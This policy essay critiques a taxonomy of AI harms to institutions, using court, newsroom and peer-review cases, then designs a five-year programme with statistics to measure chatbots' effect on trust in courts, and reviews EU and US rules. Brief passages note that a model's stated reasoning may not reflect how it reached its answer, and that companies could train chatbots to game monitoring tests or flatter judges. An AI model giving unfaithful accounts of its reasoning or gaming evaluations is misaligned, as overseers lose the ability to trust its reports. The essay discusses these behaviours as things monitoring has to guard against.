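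| Congested bureaucracy: agencies receive more than they can read | Activists swamped American election offices with records requests after 2020 | That AI is now doing this widely |
| Epistemic flood: false or merely plausible material outpaces checking | The fake Biden calls, and a fake video of Ukraine's president in 2022 | That checkers are falling behind overall |
| Unauditable authority: nobody can establish why a decision was made | A model's stated reasoning may not match how it reached its answer | That appeals and audits are failing as a result |
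| Normative centralisation: governments import a developer's values with its model | Developers write the rules for how their models behave | That these rules have changed what governments decide |
| Power concentration: states and firms need citizens less | Governments that live on oil revenue tend to be less accountable | That AI will have the same effect |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that all seven are already visible to varying degrees, which is too strong a claim for most of them. The evidence usually shows that one step in the causal chain exists, such as flattery, and the damage to an institution is inferred from it. Two of the examples did not depend on today's AI. The activists who flooded Maricopa County's election office with records requests needed only persistence, and the Ukrainian video, as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues acknowledge, predates the general-purpose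 tools that worry them.

Even the better-supported links are disputed. For belief reinforcement, the draft cites a trial with 900 participants in which giving GPT-4 personal details about people raised the odds that they would agree with it by more than 80%, enough to move someone from a 50% chance of agreeing to about 64%. But in Hackenburg and colleagues' much larger experiments, personal details added less than half a point out of 100.

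Power concentration is the most speculative of the seven, because it depends on machines replacing workers, officials and soldiers on a large scale. Congested bureaucracy is the easiest to check, because an agency knows how many comments it received, how many its staff read and how long that took.

### What to look for in five institutions

An assessor who visits an institution needs to know what the institution is for, what its decline would look like, and what else could cause the same signs.

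| Institution | Function at stake | Sign of decline | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Deciding cases on real law | More filings that cite invented cases | More lawyers and judges are checking |
| Peer review | Expert scrutiny of new research | More reviews written by AI | Reviewers read the paper and used AI to polish their notes |
| Public consultations | Learning what people want and how strongly | A surge of fluent, similar comments | People who struggle to write now have help |
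| Newsrooms | Checking facts before publication | More corrections involving invented material | Editors have become more willing to admit mistakes |
| Schools | Teaching students to do the work themselves | Coursework marks rise and exam marks do not | The exam has become harder |

The clearest cases come from courts. In June 2025 the High Court in London ruled on two cases in which lawyers had put false citations before judges. In one, a claim against Qatar National Bank, 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The claimant had used AI tools for research, and his solicitor had relied on the results without checking them. This was a serious failure by the solicitor, but the court caught the false citations, so the case is weak evidence that the court had stopped working. A count of such incidents would rise if lawyers became more careless or if judges became more vigilant.

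A case in Georgia the same month was worse because the false law got past the other side and the judge and became a ruling. The state's Court of Appeals threw out a trial judge's order in a divorce dispute because it relied on two cases that did not exist. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order, and the appeals judges suspected that AI had invented the cases. American judges were signing orders drafted by lawyers long before chatbots existed, so AI may have exposed an old weakness. A written account from the court's clerks could show how often the judge checked citations before 2023, which a count of fake cases would not reveal.

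Peer review is harder to judge from outside. Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI text, estimated in November 2025 that about a fifth of the reviews for ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, were written entirely by AI. The text would look much the same whether reviewers had pasted in papers they never read or had read the papers closely and dictated notes. Authors would miss the scrutiny the conference promised in the first case, but little would be lost in the second except some variety of style. To tell the two apart, the organisers could ask authors whether a review identified a real error, and ask reviewers to explain a criticism in their own words.

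The best-known newsroom case is the summer reading list that the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed in May 2025. Ten of its 15 books did not exist, and the freelance writer admitted using AI. The list came in a supplement from an outside company, and the paper's own journalists had not produced or checked it. About a fifth of the paper's staff had taken buyouts two months earlier. An assessor who blamed AI alone would miss both facts, and might recommend a rule on chatbots when the paper needed to have an editor read the supplement before printing it.

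Public consultations may deteriorate without anyone breaking a rule. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that officials have long treated a well-argued letter as a sign that the writer cared enough to spend time on it. If AI can write the letter in seconds, officials may misjudge how strongly people feel, even when every sender is real and sincere. Remedies can also do harm, because a strict filter will reject some genuine citizens and a more complicated form will favour organisations that can pay someone to complete it. An assessor should therefore look at who has stopped taking part as well as how many comments arrive.

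Schools have an advantage over the other four because they regularly watch students work without AI. Even so, a gap between coursework and supervised exam results is only a reason to investigate. Teachers could say whether students who do badly in the exams can explain their own essays, and under Mac Ginty's approach, they could also suggest their own signs to look for. A teacher might notice that students no longer ask questions about the homework, which could mean that a chatbot is doing it for them or that it has explained the work well.

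## How to design a monitoring programme

Suppose half the adults in a country say they trust its courts, and the government wants to know whether chatbots will change this over the next five years. Most people rarely see a court at work, so their opinion depends on someone else's account, and a chatbot can now supply one. But a judicial scandal or a growing backlog of cases could also change how many people trust the courts.

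A programme to find out could have seven parts, each guarding against a different mistake.

| Part | In this example | Mistake it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of change | A written account of how chatbots would lower trust, and a result that would refute it | Explaining any result after the fact |
| Baseline | Trust, knowledge of the courts and chatbot use at the start | Taking an old trend for a new effect |
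| Verified panel | The same real people, questioned every year | Taking a change in who answers for a change in opinion |
| Linked logs | Consenting members' conversations about courts | Relying on people's memory of what they asked |
| Randomised trial | Chance decides who reads a chatbot's account of the courts | Blaming chatbots for the effects of something else |
| Weekly model tests | The same questions about courts, put to each major model | Missing an unannounced change in a product |
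| Local case reports | Descriptions by court staff and legal advisers | Overlooking changes in the courts themselves |

### A theory that could turn out to be wrong

A theory of change describes how one thing is supposed to lead to another. Paul (2013), in *Foundations for Assessment*, gives a military example. Training and arming local guards should make them readier to resist insurgents, which should improve security. People should then feel safer and take part in local government, and the area should become more stable. If the plan fails, assessors who measured every step can see which one went wrong, but those who measured only the training and the stability can't.

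The same method works for an influence that nobody planned:

1. People ask chatbots about the courts.
2. Chatbots describe the courts less favourably than the sources people would otherwise have used.
3. People who read these answers come to trust the courts less.
4. Their loss of trust lasts.
5. Enough people change their minds to move the national figure.

If the weekly tests show that chatbots describe the courts about as favourably as newspapers do, the second link fails, and a fall in trust probably has another cause.

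Paul also recommends asking what could disrupt each link. In his example, the guards might sell their weapons. Here, users might not believe the answers, or a company might replace the model halfway through. Other routes to the same result also deserve attention. For example, someone who has never used a chatbot may trust the courts less after reading about lawyers who cited cases invented by AI. Comparing users with non-users would miss this effect of AI, so the survey should ask everyone whether they have heard of such incidents.

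A written theory also helps keep out irrelevant measures. In the *Naval War College Review*, Downes-Martin describes a 2010 meeting on metrics for Afghanistan at which someone proposed child mortality. When asked how it related to counterinsurgency, the speaker replied, "Afghan families care about their children." None of the officers present could explain why the measure did or did not belong. Zvijac (2012), in *An Alternative Approach for Operational Assessment*, warns that too many metrics are as unhelpful as none.

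One weakness of Paul's method is that assessors can keep revising a theory instead of rejecting it. In his example, security improves but people do not feel safer. Assessors are "not willing to give up on the assumption" that one leads to the other, so they look for a missing link, such as people's awareness of the improvement. They may be right, but if they add a link every time the theory fails, no result can refute it. A reader commenting on the article complained that this would confirm what commanders wanted to hear, and suggested asking people why they felt unsafe. Before it collects any data, the programme should therefore state publicly what result would refute its theory.

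### The baseline

Older surveys that asked the same question can show whether trust was already falling before chatbots arrived. If trust had been dropping by half a point a year since 2015, a further fall of 2.5 points over five years would be no evidence that chatbots reduced trust.

The baseline should also include factual questions about the courts, because a loss of trust can be justified. If judges in one region take bribes and chatbots tell people so, people will trust the courts less because they know more about them. A programme that reported only trust would record this as harm.

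### How many people the panel needs

Suppose the programme wants to detect a change of one percentage point from 50%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real. The number of people needed in each survey is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − ρ) / δ².

Here *p* is the share who trust the courts, δ is the change to detect, and ρ is the correlation between people's answers in the two surveys. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

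If each survey draws a new sample, ρ is zero and *n* is 7.84 × 0.5 / 0.0001, or 39,200 people in each of the two surveys. If the same people answer twice and their answers correlate at 0.8, *n* is 7.84 × 0.1 / 0.0001, or 7,840 people in total.

A correlation of 0.8 is optimistic over five years. With trust near 50%, it means only one person in ten gives a different answer the second time. If one in four does, the correlation is 0.5 and the panel needs 19,600 people. If 10% of members also drop out every year, 59% remain after five years, so the programme would have to recruit about 13,300 people to finish with 7,840, or 33,200 to finish with 19,600. Combining several questions about the courts into one scale would probably give steadier answers than a single yes-or-no question and reduce the number of people needed.

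With 7,840 people, the margin of error on the change is about 0.7 points. The programme can therefore fix its conclusions in advance:

| Measured change, up or down | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| More than 0.7 points | Trust has changed |
| 0.3 to 0.7 points | Unknown |
| Less than 0.3 points | Any change is smaller than one point |

If trust had not changed at all, the panel's result would be "no change worth worrying about" only about 60% of the time. The result would be "unknown" in another 35% of cases and a false alarm in 5%. With about 10,500 people, the 60% would rise to 80%. The extra people are worth paying for, because "no change worth worrying about" may well be true.

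The programme's designers should also decide beforehand to base their conclusions on the comparison between the baseline and the fifth year. If they tested for a change every year and announced any they found, the risk of at least one false alarm could rise from 5% to as much as 23%.

Even a panel of this size could not show whether chatbots or a corrupt judge had caused the change.

### Linking conversations to survey answers

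The linked logs need to show how many conversations a member had about the courts each month, with which model, and how favourable the answers were. An AI rater could extract this without passing anything else to the researchers, and staff could check a sample with members' permission.

Researchers could then see whether people who asked more often changed their views more, and whether those views had begun to change before they asked. They would still have to be careful about inferring causes, because somebody who asks a chatbot about courts twenty times in a month is probably going through a divorce or a prosecution, and how that case goes may affect their views far more than anything the chatbot wrote.

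Many members will refuse to share their logs, and people who distrust institutions may be the most likely to refuse. But members who refuse still answer the survey, so researchers can compare their trust with that of members who agreed.

### A trial among people who ask about courts

To isolate the chatbot's effect, a company could recruit consenting users who ask about the courts and randomly divide them into two groups. One group would get the chatbot's usual answers. The other would get ordinary search results for questions about the courts and use the chatbot as normal for everything else. Both groups would answer the panel's questions about trust.

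The trial can be fairly small because it covers only people whom chatbots should affect if the theory is right. Suppose 40% of adults use chatbots and half of those ask about the courts. Then 20% of adults are exposed, so these conversations can lower national trust in the courts by one point only if they lower it by an average of five points among those adults.

A panel would need about 314 people (7,840 / 25) to detect a five-point change at a correlation of 0.8. A trial needs twice that number in each of its two groups, or about 1,250 people in total, because it compares two changes and both contain error.

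Some people in the search group will open another company's chatbot instead. If this halves the difference between the groups, the trial needs four times as many people.

| People needed at the end | Answers correlate at 0.8 | Answers correlate at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Panel, one-point national change | 7,840 | 19,600 |
| Trial, five-point difference | 1,250 | 3,140 |
| Trial, difference halved to 2.5 points | 5,020 | 12,540 |

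The trial could also refute the theory. With the difference halved and the numbers in the last row, the margin of error is about 1.75 points. If the groups are less than 0.75 points apart, the results rule out a difference of 2.5 points, and the theory is wrong about an effect large enough to matter nationally. The halving is a guess, but participants' logs from other chatbots would help correct it.

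A one-year trial would catch an effect that builds quickly and then levels off. Small effects that never fade would take the full five years to find, and keeping thousands of people in their assigned groups for that long would be hard.

Without a company's help, researchers could offer free subscriptions to a random half of a sample. If the offer changed the behaviour of only one person in five, the difference between the groups would shrink to a fifth of its size, and the trial would need 25 times as many people. At a correlation of 0.8, the smallest trial in the table would grow from 1,250 people to about 31,400. Neither design would measure what users pass on to friends who never ask a chatbot about courts.

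### Weekly tests and local reports

For the weekly tests, the programme could write 200 questions, such as whether someone without a lawyer can get a fair hearing. Asking each of five models every question 20 times, within the range Metaxa and Engler recommend, would produce 20,000 answers a week, or 5.2 million over five years. The five-year total would cost $52,000 at a hypothetical price of one cent an answer. Each model's weekly share of unfavourable answers would have a margin of error of at most about 1.5 points. A smaller set of questions about hospitals would show whether a model had become more negative about courts only or about public services generally.

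Clerks and legal advisers at a dozen courts could write the local reports, producing a page twice a year and stating how they knew what they reported. Downes-Martin advises giving such people topics, and the reasons for them, instead of a long list of numbers to collect, because he had seen such lists lead people to invent figures. When a colonel asked troops whether they collected every metric or made some up, they shuffled their feet and asked if it was a trick question. The head of planning at a civilian organisation told Downes-Martin that he made up the figures he did not have.

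A court clerk could more usefully report whether people now arrive with different expectations of the judge. These reports might also show that a court closed its public enquiry desk in the same month that local trust fell.

### Rules for the assessors

AI developers should not choose the questions or approve the results. Neither should the justice ministry, which has its own interest in high trust. Funders should commit the money for all five years at the start, so that nobody can cancel the programme after a bad result.

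No bonus, fine or political target should depend on the trust figure. A company under that pressure could train its chatbot to praise judges.

Assessors should keep perhaps 50 of the 200 test questions secret, so that companies can't train models to do well on them. Secrecy would also let assessors swap questions later without anyone noticing. To rule this out, they can publish a digital fingerprint of the secret questions at the start and release the questions themselves at the end. If anyone had changed a word, the fingerprint would no longer match.

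Downes-Martin suggests an adversarial review in which one team argues that the campaign will succeed, another argues that it will fail, and a senior assessor decides between them and publishes both cases with the evidence. If there is only one team, it should write the pessimistic case first, because officers lean towards optimism. AI monitors have more to gain from finding an effect than from finding none, so a single team should begin with the case that chatbots made no difference.

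He also recommends that the people who answer headquarters' requests for data not assess the campaign as well, because the requests always take priority. A monitoring programme with several funders would have the same problem.

"Unknown" has to be an acceptable final answer, including in the ministers' summary. The programme should preserve every model answer, with its date and model version, together with the survey responses and scoring rules. Its designers should also list anything important that they chose not to measure.

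### Surveillance and persuasion

Someone who asks a chatbot about courts may be facing charges, planning to sue an employer or trying to get away from a violent partner. A file that links these conversations to names and political opinions would interest prosecutors, employers and the partner.

Several limits would help protect members. One organisation could hold the names and another the data, so that neither could identify a member on its own. The government would receive only totals for groups of at least a set size. Legislators could bar police and courts from using the records. Members could withdraw and have their data deleted.

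Laws can change, though, and a later government might want the file. The safest course is to delete members' own words once raters have coded and checked them. This is probably the right choice even though it conflicts with the rule about preserving raw data, because later researchers could not recode the conversations or catch errors in the coding. The models' answers to the weekly tests contain no one's private information, so they can stay in the archive permanently.

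Monitoring could also become a tool of persuasion. A ministry that learns which AI answers raise trust in the courts may ask companies for more of them. In Paul's example, when people did not feel safer, the remedy was to make them aware that security had improved. The message may have been true and useful, but a less scrupulous government could run the same campaign about courts that had not improved.

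The programme should therefore never set a desirable level of trust or test messages written to raise it. It should also publish its results to everyone at the same time. Publication could help people who want to undermine the courts, but they would gain little from a comparison of ordinary chatbot answers with search results.

### What European and American rules allow

In the European Union, researchers may soon be able to demand some of this data. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced that ChatGPT was now a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The Act places extra duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. By January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce the systemic risks of its service, including risks to elections, fundamental rights, public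 security and mental well-being.

It is unclear how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. The Commission calls it a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because its functions include searching the web to answer queries, according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). But ChatGPT often answers without searching. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that its 159.1 million search users in the EU are only part of its audience. They think the chat function could count as a "related system" that OpenAI must also assess, but the Commission has not decided. The rules might therefore not cover a conversation about courts in which ChatGPT never searched the web.

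Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers access to data for studying systemic risks. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) explain the conditions for non-public data. Applicants must belong to a research institution, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect personal data and publish their results free of charge. The national regulator has 80 working days to send the company a formal request or explain why it will not, though it can extend the deadline. The company can ask for changes, but commercial concerns are not automatic grounds for refusal. Researchers may have to work in a secure environment without taking any data away, which would suit the linked logs.

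The listed risks do not mention trust in courts, so an applicant would probably have to rely on "civic discourse". Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch is already using this kind of access to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews harm news sites. But access to data does not include a right to make a company run a trial. Researchers could ask for the results of experiments the company had already run, but it can object that the data does not exist.

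The procedure is also new. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) finds that legal, technical and organisational barriers still hinder research. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had not given researchers adequate access even to public data.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for developers of the most advanced models. Developers can meet these duties by following a code of practice, which its chairs describe as voluntary (*AI Act Documents*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits signatories to assessing systemic risks continuously, monitoring models after release and reviewing their safety framework at least once a year.

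CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that signatories to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must always assess, including harmful manipulation. A slow change in trust that nobody intended fits that category poorly. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) points to a broader list that includes risks to societal well-being, such as harm to democratic processes. Signatories must consider this list, but each company decides which of those risks its model poses.

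American states have concentrated on other harms. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's legislature, counts 16 states with chatbot laws by the end of July 2026. These laws overwhelmingly address emotional dependence, self-harm and delusional thinking. A White House order discourages burdensome state laws on AI but exempts child safety, so several states have focused on minors. JCOTS finds no independent, verifiable safety testing of commercial chatbots and recommends laws that require companies to disclose more.

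American researchers could run the panel and the local reports without any company's permission. The weekly tests carry more legal risk. Metaxa and Engler warn that some AI companies may take legal action to discourage such research, as some social media companies have. They want legislators to protect researchers who test models in the public interest.

### Whether to start now

Jonathan Schroden argued in the *Naval War College Review* that the American military should stop its operations assessments until it had fixed them. He described a "failure cycle" in which poor guidance left assessors badly trained, so they produced poor assessments. Commanders lost interest in these, and nobody senior then pressed for better guidance. Schroden thought the assessments of Afghanistan did as much harm as good and kept skilled analysts from more useful work. He wanted the military to find a senior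 advocate first, then rewrite its guidance and train specialists.

More assessments would not have broken the cycle. Participants at a 2010 NATO conference listed over twenty separate assessments of the whole Afghan campaign. Downes-Martin accepted Schroden's diagnosis, published in the same journal issue, but replied that regional commanders already had the authority to improve their own assessments and should not wait for headquarters.

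AI monitoring could fall into a similar cycle. If several groups publish conflicting dashboards built on untested methods, officials may learn to ignore them all, and then nobody will pay for better ones.

Metaxa and Engler want continuous monitoring to begin now, because nobody can later find out what a chatbot would have answered this week. JCOTS draws a related lesson from social media, where a lack of public data delayed any response to the harms.

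These positions are largely compatible. Schroden objected to judgements that nobody had good reason to trust, while Metaxa and Engler are mainly worried about losing records. A programme can address both concerns by starting the weekly tests and the baseline survey immediately, but publishing no verdict on influence until it has tested its methods. For example, an outsider could give the assessors simulated survey datasets, some with a hidden one-point shift and some without, and see whether they can tell which is which.

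A programme that starts early may save millions of answers to the wrong questions. But an extra model answer costs very little, whereas each extra metric in Afghanistan took up the time of soldiers in the field. The surveys are more expensive. At an illustrative $20 an interview, a baseline of 13,300 people would cost $266,000, five times as much as five years of weekly tests.

Zvijac would go further than Schroden and give up a fixed end state. He thinks assessment should help a commander decide what to do next as conditions change. That is sensible for AI, which may look very different in five years, but a programme that kept revising its questions could not measure change over that period. A programme could instead keep the trust question and most of the test questions unchanged, and replace a few of the others every year.
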